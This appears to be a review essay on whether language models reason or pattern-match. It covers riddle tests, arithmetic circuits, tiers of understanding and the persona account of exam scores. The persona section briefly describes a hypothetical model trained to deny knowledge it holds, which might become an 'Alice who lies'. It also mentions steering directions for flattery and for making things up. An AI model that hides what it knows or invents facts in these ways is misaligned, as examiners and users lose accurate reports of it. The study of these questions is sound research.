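*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 30 riddles from the internet, with a few words changed in each to remove the trick. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday. A model that responds mainly to how a riddle looks should still invent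 clever explanations for the altered versions.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every item ten times. They got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but 50.7% of the altered ones, and all nine did worse on the altered versions. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't one. One hundred people answered six items each, and they got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

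The most telling result comes from a memorisation test in which the researchers showed each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. We would expect this if familiar wording led the model to recall a stored answer, whereas a general difficulty with easy questions wouldn't explain it.

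The comparison with people is uneven because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle but couldn't do the same for the models. The models' advantage on genuine riddles may therefore come largely from familiarity. The altered riddles don't have this problem. However, the researchers switched off extended reasoning for every model and asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the result doesn't show how the same models would do if they worked through the riddles at length.

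Fascendini and colleagues conclude that the models don't evaluate what a problem requires, but this is too strong for their data. The models gave inventive answers to 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones, so changing a few words had a considerable effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal answer when it should have.

### How a network subtracts 68 from 226

None of these tests involves examining a model's internal workings. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how models do simple arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) and found a mechanism very close to a collection of tricks. They gave four openly available models, mainly Llama3-8B, bare problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it had to give the answer in one step, without written working.

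To find the parts of the network that matter, they ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activations of one component with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable, the component contributes to the answer. A few attention heads turned out to copy the two numbers and the operation sign to the last position in the text. There, neurons in the second half of the network build up the answer. (A neuron here is a single unit in the step that transforms each token's list of numbers separately.)

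Each neuron *n* has an activation *aₙ*, which depends on the problem, and a fixed list of numbers **v**ₙ. The output of a layer is the sum

***h** = Σₙ aₙ***v**ₙ*

so a strongly active neuron adds a lot of its own list to the result. Many of these lists raise the scores of particular answers. For example, one neuron is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number or a result leaves a certain remainder on division, when it has certain digits in certain places, or when the two numbers are equal. Some respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information on to later layers. For 226 − 68, several neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they lift it above the alternatives.

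The researchers needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, to reproduce the model's correct answers well. They compared the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation with a catalogue of such rules, and 91% matched at least one. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the problems that most activated it had at least a 60% overlap with the problems the rule covers.

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the models use these rules to get their answers. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In another test, they used the numbers in each problem to predict which rules should apply, and switched off only neurons for those rules. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons for unrelated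 rules. They also tested copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, and switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they examined.

In the paper's headline result, the circuit recovered 96% of the right answer's score when the researchers held everything outside it at its average activation. On this scale, 0% is the network with every component averaged out and 100% is the intact network. But the circuit contained whole layers, so the figure shows where the arithmetic happens, not how much of it the rules explain. The evidence for the rules is the 91% match and the damage from switching neurons off. The researchers also chose the categories by looking for patterns that people can recognise, and measured the circuit only on problems the model answers correctly.

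In a comparison of 50 problems that the model answered correctly and 50 that it got wrong, the wrong ones had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the score of the right answer. The model therefore seems to fail because its rules are inexact, for instance because a neuron for even numbers doesn't respond to every even number.

### When a bag of rules becomes an algorithm

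Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. The main reply is that many partial rules can together form an algorithm if they combine correctly. For example, 226 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and 68 leaves 5, so their difference must leave 4. Similar rules give the difference's remainders on division by 11 and 13. Together, the three remainders identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000, so a system that used only such rules, without errors, would subtract perfectly whenever the answer was in that range. The researchers' catalogue includes remainder rules for all three divisors.

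A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 has to respond to the difference between the two numbers, so it performs a rough subtraction. Its estimate is an intermediate variable because it is present in the activations and affects the answer. The school method doesn't include this estimate, but people who estimate before they calculate use something similar. The arithmetic study is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't follow the school procedure, but poor evidence that it has no internal steps.

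The two sides disagree about how general the rules are. One way to measure this is to compare the number of parts with the number of cases they cover. A table needs one entry per case. There are 90,601 additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, the range in the study, and Llama3-8B uses about 3,200 important neurons for them, or one for every 28 sums. The school method needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. By this crude count, the model's method is much more general than a table but much less general than the school method. The count ignores how much information each neuron holds, though, and the comparison may be unfair to the model because a digit-by-digit method is hard to apply when a whole number arrives as one token. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads single digits might work differently.

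Another measure is how accuracy changes as the problems become less familiar. An experimenter could track Højer's δ, the shortfall from certainty when a rule of logic dictates the answer, from common cases to rare ones. It would stay small if the model used a general rule, but should rise in poorly covered cases if the model used a patchwork of patterns. A lookup table could also keep δ small, but only over a range that it has room to store, so a small δ over a much wider range would be strong evidence of a general procedure.

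The cipher experiments come close to this measurement. A general decoder would treat the size of the shift as a variable, so a shift of 12 would be no harder than a shift of 13. GPT-4 did much worse with 12. o1-preview did equally well with both when the sentences were probable, but still did worse with 12 when they were improbable, so its decoding rule was more general than GPT-4's but not fully general.

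## The view that reasoning and pattern matching are not opposites

A model that decodes common ciphers better than rare ones, but still decodes many of the rare ones, behaves neither like a lookup table nor like a general rule. Some philosophers and psychologists find this unsurprising because they think reasoning and pattern matching are not opposites. Those in an older tradition judge a system by what it can do across enough varied cases, regardless of its internal mechanisms. Under a recent proposal, researchers do examine those mechanisms and expect to find several kinds working side by side.

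### Judging a system by what it can do

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The questions can cover almost any field of human activity. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer Turing gives for the sum is 100 too low, which fits his later remark that a machine playing this game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

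Turing compares the imitation game to a viva voce, the oral exam that teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Each question builds on the previous answer, so a machine that could only recite the sonnet would soon be stuck.

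Turing accepts that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He says this needn't trouble us if the machine plays the imitation game well. Success in the game therefore isn't meant to show that the machine goes through the same intermediate steps as a person.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a related approach to belief in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which examines systems whose behaviour we can explain and predict by attributing beliefs to them. For example, we might predict a chess program's next move by assuming it wants to keep its queen and knows that a rook is attacking it. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. *True Believers* (1981) contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can only guess at. On the other, it is more like having style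 or talent, which is a matter of interpretation.

Dennett holds that whether a system has beliefs is an objective matter, settled by how well we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Philosophers usually call him an instrumentalist for this, as Protevi (2016) notes. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes his claim that the patterns we describe in terms of belief and desire persist through physical variations that might as well be random, so two systems built quite differently could hold the same belief.

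The strategy yields demanding predictions about language models. A model that has learned that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas should be able to identify what would change if Texas moved its capital to Houston. When asked for the capital of the state that contains a given city, it should change its answer for Dallas and El Paso but not for Chicago.

### How many questions would be enough

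In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) discusses Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In a friendly conversation, an ordinary user has a simple exchange with a system and doesn't notice or care how it differs from a person. In aggressive probing, an expert designs an experiment to expose the differences. Rapaport thinks it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many such tests before many judges than whether it has passed "the" Turing test.

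People who judge reasoning by behaviour should therefore want questions from many fields, follow-ups that depend on earlier answers, altered versions of familiar problems and judges who know where language models tend to fail. A closed exam provides little of this. Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects, but it takes one answer to each question and has no follow-ups about what would change if a detail were different. On this view, its score reflects only a small sample of the relevant behaviour. By the same standard, the models' poor results on the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues altered are evidence against their reasoning, whatever mechanism produced the answers.

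This approach can expose only a shortcut that fails somewhere in the range of questions. Block's table machine was meant to show that one that works throughout the range would go undetected. A defender could reply that a method that always works isn't a shortcut, which seems right for some methods. It would be odd to deny that a system can subtract just because it uses remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 instead of the school method.

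However, these remainders start to repeat at 1,001, so the system would answer 4 instead of 1,005 when asked for 2,000 − 995. An examiner whose questions all had answers up to 1,000 would miss these errors, while someone who had studied the mechanism could say exactly where they begin. Behaviour can distinguish a shortcut from a general method only within the tested range. Any conclusion about questions beyond that range relies on an assumption about the mechanism.

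### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, and argue that a single model can use mechanisms of very different depth. The lowest are recall of memorised text, statistics about short sequences of words, and rules of thumb that exploit shallow correlations. None of these involves understanding. They place three tiers above these and look for evidence of each inside the network.

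**Conceptual understanding** requires a single internal pattern, or feature, for something that texts describe in many ways. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge. The feature also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge.

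**State-of-the-world understanding** requires the model to connect features into facts. The more demanding version also requires it to update those facts as things change. The evidence for updating comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers could read the state of every square from its activations. When they changed the internal record of a disc, the network proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board.

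**Principled understanding** requires a compact mechanism that produces the right answers for a whole class of problems. One example is a one-layer network that researchers trained to add numbers on a circle of 113 steps, where 55 + 71 = 13. It first memorised its training examples and failed on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it also got nearly all the other sums right, and the researchers found that it was treating numbers as rotations. They measured how much of its performance came from rotation and how much from memory by switching off the rotation mechanism and, separately, everything else.

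A simple exam question illustrates the tiers: "A meeting begins at nine o'clock and lasts five hours. Ben leaves one hour before the end. When does he leave?" The answer is one o'clock, which a model might give because it has memorised a very similar question. If it has the concept of nine o'clock, one feature should respond to "9:00", to "nine" and to a picture of a clock face, and changing this feature should change the answer. If it keeps track of the situation, its activations should represent that the meeting ends at two, and changing that end time to five should make it answer "four". If it has the principle, the same mechanism should add hours for every starting time and length, and switching it off should worsen its answers to all such questions.

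One answer can involve several tiers. For example, a model could recall that five hours after nine is two, represent that as the end of the meeting, and use it correctly. It is a mistake to ask whether such a model reasoned or remembered, because it did both at different steps.

The evidence is weakest for the highest tier. The network that learned rotations did nothing else, and Beckmann and Queloz point out that its mechanism stays fixed once training ends. They treat finding a new principle during a task as a separate ability. Some evidence also suggests that models drop a deeper mechanism when a simpler one will do. Near the end of a game, with few squares left, Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simple rules of thumb were enough.

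### Soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, go further and argue that people usually reason about everyday events by pattern matching. They wrote 433 short problems, each with a blank and two possible answers, in 11 categories. In one problem, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". Other problems give the outcome and ask for the cause. Some concern directions. For example, if a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali.

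The 142 participants got 71% right on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better when an action changed an object's state (92%) than when a similar action left it unchanged (79%). They also did slightly better on compass directions to distant things such as cities (64%) than to nearby things such as paintings (58%), although distance doesn't affect the answer. In a later set of problems that differed by a single word, 79% said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

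Many of the 46 language models made errors similar to people's. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google, matched people most closely. Across the 22 combinations of category and question format, the strength of its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. The match between models and people on individual problems remained after the researchers accounted for how common the wording was.

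Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the mechanism in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They made two kinds of change to each problem: replacing "painting" with "mountain", which changes the content but not the answer, and replacing "north" with "south", which changes both the relation and the answer. They then estimated how much the model's preference between the two answers would shift if they replaced a head's activations with those from the changed text. This gave each head one score for sensitivity to content and another for sensitivity to abstract relations.

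The activations of the most content-sensitive heads predicted human accuracy better than those of the most abstraction-sensitive heads. Switching off the content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match between the model's answers and people's, while switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The results were similar across the 15 models in this part of the study. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models respond in human-like ways because they match patterns, with the whole situation, including its particular objects, calling up a response, and that people probably do the same.

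The experiment gives good evidence that the models used content, but there are several reasons to be careful about the rest:

- The researchers intervened only on models. Their claim about people depends on similar errors, which different mechanisms could produce.
- Gemma 4 12B got only 61% right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both resembled people less. Studdiford and Lupyan could not examine the mechanisms of these best models, so the study says little about how a model earns a high score.
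- Where two problems differ only in an irrelevant word, a head that responds to that word is bound to have an advantage in predicting which one people find harder. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because switching off the content-sensitive heads also did more damage to the models' preference for right answers.
- Some "errors" may be sensible readings. A story that mentions soup and then a stove suggests that the stove matters to the soup.

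The paper also reports some details carelessly. It gives the number of models as 46 in one place and 25 in another, and the number of people in the repeat test as both 70 and 49. That test was meant to rule out guessing. Studdiford and Lupyan report that a wrong answer the first time made a second wrong answer 3.84 times as likely, but they describe repeating only the questions people got wrong, so it is unclear what they compared.

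### If people also depend on content

Earlier research also supports the wider claim about people. Studdiford and Lupyan cite studies going back to the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s, in which people applied a rule of the form "if P, then Q" correctly in one setting but failed to apply it in another. In Lupyan's earlier work, people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. Some who correctly called it even still judged it "less even" than 400.

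If human reasoning is like this, then an error that depends on content doesn't show that a system can't reason. If confusing the painting with the mountain showed that a model can't reason, it would show the same of most people. This argument removes an objection to the claim that models reason, but it isn't evidence for the claim, since a system with no grasp of directions could make the same errors.

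The degree of dependence still matters. On the altered riddles, for example, familiar wording misled the models far more than it misled people. Studdiford and Lupyan also grant that someone who puts the painting on the wrong side of Ali can recognise the mistake on reflection, and that people use diagrams and written procedures when a problem requires abstraction. A fair comparison would give models the same opportunity, but this study instructed them to reply with only the missing word or phrase.

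### What could count against a mixture

The idea that models contain a mixture of mechanisms fits these results, perhaps too easily, because any shortcut researchers find can be assigned to the lower tiers and any general procedure to the top one. Beckmann and Queloz cite the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues among their examples of sophisticated circuits in large models, because some of the neurons track remainders. Nikankin and colleagues concluded from the same neurons that the models use no robust algorithm. The tiers can't settle that disagreement without a rule for how general a mechanism must be to count as a principle.

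A claim about a particular model and a particular set of questions is much easier to refute. Suppose someone says that a model answers the question about Ben by working out when the meeting ends. If researchers edit the model's activations so that they represent the meeting as ending at five instead of two, and the model still answers "one", the claim is probably wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan's account could have failed a similar test, if switching off the abstraction-sensitive heads had done the greater damage.

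## The view that the exam is sat by a simulated character

When a chatbot answers "one o'clock" to the question about Ben, it writes as a polite and knowledgeable assistant. Some researchers think this assistant is one of many characters, or personas, that the network can write as, each with its own knowledge, habits and errors. They attribute an exam score both to the character that training and the prompt have brought out and to the network that has to produce the character's answers.

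### From simulators to the persona selection model

The writer known as janus gave an influential version of this account in "Simulators", a 2022 LessWrong essay. It compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern how planets move without being planets. Similarly, the network supplies rules for continuing any text. If a text starts as a doctor's letter, it will probably continue as one, so a doctor of sorts seems to be writing. janus calls this doctor a simulacrum and the network a simulator. On this account, the network doesn't need to go through the events in a real doctor's mind, because it only has to continue the text.

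Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the idea to chatbots and credit janus among its earlier proponents. They argue that prediction training teaches a network to write as real people, fictional characters and AI systems, because predicting a novel or a forum thread well requires tracking what each participant knows and wants. Later training refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and this is the character that chatbot users mainly talk to.

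One experiment shows how a character can change a factual answer. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names probably lives in the 19th century, so the training seems to have made a 19th-century character more likely. An examiner would mark 38 as wrong, although the same network could presumably answer correctly as a different character.

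Activations also provide evidence. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that separates the Assistant from other characters, and the same direction exists in the network before any assistant training. When they pushed the activations away from the Assistant's end, models seemed to stop identifying themselves as AI systems. Other researchers found directions for traits such as flattery and making things up, and could produce each behaviour by adding its direction to the activations. These interventions are good evidence that a network represents character traits and uses them. However, they mostly concern manner and honesty, and Marks and colleagues warn that the features researchers can interpret may be mainly those that later training reuses, which would make the evidence look too favourable.

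Exam errors are harder to interpret on this account, because a wrong answer can mean that the character wouldn't know the answer or that the network can't work it out. Similarly, if a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not know any better. Marks and colleagues think that a model's strangest mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 or giving bizarre answers to altered riddles, come from the limits of the network. A character can be reliably right only if the network can produce the right answers, by whatever method, so the most successful character gives the best estimate of what the network can do.

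This flexibility is also a weakness, because no pattern of errors can refute the account if human-like errors are attributed to the character and all others to the network. To test the account, researchers need a way to identify the character without relying on the exam score.

It is also unclear how much later training adds. The choice of character could explain much of the final score if this training only brings out abilities the network already has, but it explains less if the training builds new ways of solving problems. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their earlier training, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities from scratch. The issue matters for reasoning models because they get a lot of later training.

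### The score as a weighted average

The account has a simple mathematical form:

*P(answer | question, prompt) = Σ P(persona | prompt) · P(answer | persona, question)*

The sum runs over all personas. The first factor is the weight the prompt gives to a persona, and the second is the probability that this persona would give the answer.

Suppose a model can write as an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or as a novice, who is right 40% of the time. If the prompt makes it write as the expert with probability 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. If a different prompt raises that probability to 0.95, the expected score rises to 87.5%, although neither character has become more accurate.

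The formula doesn't specify how the network computes the expert's answer. If the expert answers the Dallas question with "Austin" 99% of the time, the number in the formula is 0.99 whether or not the network represents Texas before producing the answer. Knowing that an expert character sat the exam would therefore tell us little about whether the network used the intermediate variables to compute the answers.

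Marks and colleagues seem to claim more than this when they say that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires understanding the long multiplication algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues studied only simpler arithmetic problems without written working, but their results suggest that a network can write the answers of someone good at arithmetic without following the method taught at school.

The formula also assumes that the question doesn't affect which persona answers it. *The Persona Selection Model* gives an example of how this could fail. A network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or to write as Alice but switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up.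 In the second case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics. In either case, an examiner who concluded that the network had no information about them would be wrong. To allow for such switching, the weight should be P(persona | prompt, question).

If a model answers many questions in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the prompt too. A good predictor should treat them as evidence about who is answering. Take the expert and the novice with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. After one wrong answer, the expert's weight should fall to

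*(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28*

and the chance of a right answer to the next question falls from 75% to 54%. After one right answer, the expert's weight rises to 0.84 and the chance of another right answer to 82%. The account therefore makes a prediction that a single total can't confirm or refute: a model should do worse after it has seen mistakes in its own part of the conversation.

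*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports similar evidence from chess. Karvonen trained a small network to predict the next character in written records of games. Using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a variable from activations, he found that the network estimated both the position on the board and the players' skill. Estimating skill would help it predict moves, because weak and strong players make different ones. Adding a "skill" vector to the activations made the network win up to 2.6 times as often. The gain was greatest in games that opened with random moves, which resemble beginners' play.

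Karvonen raised the network's level of play without teaching it anything, so it could evidently play better than it had been playing. This is the clearest support for the idea that a score depends on a character as well as on the network's ability. But the network was small and had been trained only on chess, not to be an assistant. The skill vector also doesn't show how the network finds a strong move.

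### What a "meta-personality" would be

If a model can write as many different characters, one could describe it by the full range of those characters and what each can do. "Meta-personality" is a possible name for this range, though the term has no settled use. A model's capability profile, its pattern of scores across many tasks, would then partly describe its characters.

A profile from a single prompt is a very partial description, as an invented example shows:

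| | Medicine exam | Law exam |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor character | 90% | 50% |
| Lawyer character | 50% | 90% |
| Model A, an equal mixture of the two | 70% | 70% |
| Model B, one generalist | 70% | 70% |

The two models have the same profile but different ranges. An examiner could tell them apart by changing the prompt. If "You are a doctor" selects the doctor, model A's scores should move towards 90% and 50%, while model B's should stay where they are. Repeating the exam could also help. If model A picks one character at the start and keeps to it, its medicine score should be near 90% in some sittings and near 50% in others, averaging 70%. Model B should score about 70% every time.

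"Personality" is an odd word for differences of this kind. Psychologists usually measure personality by asking about typical behaviour, with no right answers, and measure ability by asking people to do their best. A meta-personality in the proposed sense would combine the two, which is reasonable only if changing a model's character also changes what it gets right.

### Careless characters

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time answered exam questions better when prompted to act as an expert in the subject than when prompted to act as an expert in a different one. These models are long out of date, but the result encouraged people to start their prompts with "You are an expert".

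Later work used the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that prompts could shift models' answers to standard personality questionnaires. When researchers prompted for extreme levels of all five traits at once, the trait scores of the two most controllable models moved by at least 2.5 points on average. Smaller models were harder to control.

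In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested whether such prompts also change exam scores. They described a character with a string of adjectives and told the model to respond accordingly. For a character low in conscientiousness, they used adjectives such as "extremely" messy, lazy, negligent and careless. In the three model families whose results they discuss, this prompt caused what they call substantial drops on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It also lowered their scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. Prompts for high extraversion made models less truthful but had little effect on general knowledge.

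The drop on MMLU fits the formula, since a careless character should make more mistakes than a conscientious one. But it also fits the simpler explanation that the models followed an instruction in the prompt to be careless. The two explanations may not differ much in practice, and under both, the lower score reflects the prompt and not a lack of ability.

In the same paper, a prompt that combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high neuroticism lowered the models' MMLU scores by less than 3 points, while their scores on one test of moral judgement fell by more than 20 points in two of the model families. If carelessness alone lowers MMLU scores so much, it is unclear why adding hostility and anxiety should almost remove the effect. A supporter of the persona account could say that the combined prompt suggests a villain, and villains are often competent. That is plausible,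 but nobody could have predicted it from the formula. Fitz and colleagues used only one style of prompt and acknowledge that small changes in wording can cause large swings.

Measurements of the traits are not very stable. In PERSIST, a study of more than 25 openly available models (Tosato and colleagues, 2025), changing the order of the questions shifted models' personality scores, and detailed persona descriptions could make the answers vary more. *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling models' traits, also describes personality tests of language models as sensitive to how researchers conduct them. A trait that changes with the order of the questions is a poor basis for explaining an exam score.

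### Asking for a weak student

A model can act careless, for instance by picking an option without working through the question. Playing a student who doesn't know the answer may be harder. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from a US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and both parts of the SAT, an American college admission test. In separate runs, they told each model to answer as a weak, an average or a strong student.

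The instructions made little difference, typically less than one percentage point. Across all 84 combinations of model and exam in the published results, the weak-student prompt lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, and accuracy rose in 35 of them. GPT-5 scored 92.4% on SAT mathematics without a student prompt and 91.4% as a weak student. A few changes were larger. The biggest fall was 5.5 points, for the small model Llama2-13B on the medical questions, but GPT-4.1 improved by 2.7 points on SAT reading and writing when told to be weak.

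If an expert is right 90% of the time and a novice 40%, a fall of 0.2 points would mean that the prompt had moved only 0.4% of the weight from the expert to the novice. Either the prompt hardly selected the weak student, or the student it selected knew nearly as much as the Assistant. A researcher can't tell which from the scores, but could find out by reading the character from the activations, as Karvonen did for skill. If a weak-student pattern is clearly present while accuracy stays the same, the character does not affect what the model gets right, which would be a serious problem for the account.

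Li and colleagues call the result a curse of knowledge and suggest that the models' tendency to answer correctly overrides the instruction. Their experiment doesn't establish this cause. They deliberately gave the models little description of a weak student and no examples of real students' errors, and they grant that examples or further training might help. So the models might still be able to write convincing wrong answers, as Yudkowsky's actress plays another person's errors. The study does show that a short role description, the usual way of asking for a persona, is not enough.

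This makes the careless characters in the study by Fitz and colleagues look like weaker evidence about knowledge. A prompt can apparently make a model's answers less careful, but it doesn't easily remove the model's knowledge of what causes a disease or how to solve an equation. If that is right, the Assistant and the weak student use the same knowledge and methods, which belong to the network and account for most of an exam score.

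### Four Spanish health exams

Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to be human-like, so another test is whether the same questions are hard for models and people. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The exams share the same format, with four options per question, and had 839 valid questions in total.

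The researchers tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models. Each answered once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that described it as an expert, which made 12 configurations. The best one, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, got 795 questions right, or 94.8%. It missed one of the 203 medicine questions. The average human candidate got 65.3% in medicine, 61.3% in pharmacy and 55.9% in nursing.

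The expert prompt changed a model's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on average and by 0.9 at most. GPT-5.2 at high effort was slightly less accurate with it. These results are weak evidence against the persona account, because the scores had little room to rise, and if developers have already trained the Assistant to answer as an expert, asking for an expert should change nothing. The failure of the weak-student prompt is stronger evidence, because those scores had plenty of room to fall.

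For 828 questions, the researchers had both the human results and an answer from every configuration. They calculated the share of candidates and the share of configurations that got each question right. The rank correlation between the two was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.45. A correlation of 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models, and 0 would mean that the orders were unrelated. For individual exams, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for medicine to 0.49 for psychology.

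A low correlation was to be expected to some extent, because all 12 configurations got 668 of the questions right, and a question that every model gets right can't be ranked against the others. To allow for this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that differ from people only in being better. Every question has one level of difficulty for everyone, and the models have a fixed advantage Δ. If *h* is the chance that a candidate gets a question right and *m* is the chance that a model does, the basic idea is

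*log(m / (1 − m)) = log(h / (1 − h)) + Δ*

With Δ = 3, for example, a model would have a 95% chance of correctly answering a question that half of the candidates get right, and an 83% chance on one that a fifth of them get right. The models would do better than the candidates on every question, but the questions that are harder for people would still be harder for the models. The researchers set Δ to match the models' real average score and ran the simulation 2,000 times. It predicted a correlation of 0.63, and no run produced one as low as 0.40.

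The simulation also predicted about 51 questions that every configuration would get right but fewer than half of the candidates would, and there were actually 147. There were no questions that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong. The simulation reproduced this absence, so it follows from the models' high scores.

The idea that the Assistant is a very good version of the average candidate therefore doesn't fit the results. Certain questions are much easier for models than their difficulty for people would suggest. The reason could be better recall of rare facts, or the questions could resemble material in the training data. The exams took place in January 2026, but García-Hidalgo and colleagues point out that the models could still have been exposed to similar questions earlier.

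Li and colleagues found the same mismatch on other exams. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for models was 0.13 on the medical licensing questions and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the medical questions that people found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models.

The models' mistakes on the Spanish exams provide less evidence of a difference. When a configuration was wrong, it chose the wrong option most popular with human candidates 63.7% of the time. The researchers expected 64.9% based on how people's wrong answers were spread over the options, and the gap is well within the margin of error. Both people and models seem to favor plausible wrong answers, which they could do without sharing a misconception.

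The researchers also looked for simpler explanations of the scores. Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6%, compared with 25% for guessing, and a classifier that used 11 surface features did no better. After adjusting for how hard the questions were for humans, the researchers found no clear sign that models did better on the questions this classifier got right. On 24 nursing and pharmacy questions that came with a picture, the configurations were right 71.2% of the time without seeing it. The picture may have been unnecessary for some of these questions, but either way a correct answer is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

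The researchers also had a language model label 238 explanations that GPT-5.2 gave for correct answers. The labelling model classed 59% as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning, though clinical reasoning was the more common label in medicine. As García-Hidalgo and colleagues say, such labels describe the text of the explanations and not GPT-5.2's computation.

Each configuration was tested only once on each exam, and the 12 configurations were related, so the results give only a rough measure of how hard each question is for models. The study also had only totals for the human candidates, not individual results. The very best candidates might depart from the average order of difficulty too, in which case the models could still resemble them. Moreover, the Assistant is meant to be an AI character that draws on human ones, so it needn't have the profile of any human candidate. That would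 reconcile the persona account with the results, but the account would then no longer predict which questions a model will get wrong.

### How many dimensions the scores have

Researchers have also looked for structure in capability profiles without starting from human personality. They tabulate each model's score on each benchmark, then use factor analysis or a similar method to find a few underlying dimensions that account for most of the differences in scores. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in law and programming, one dimension can summarise much of the table.

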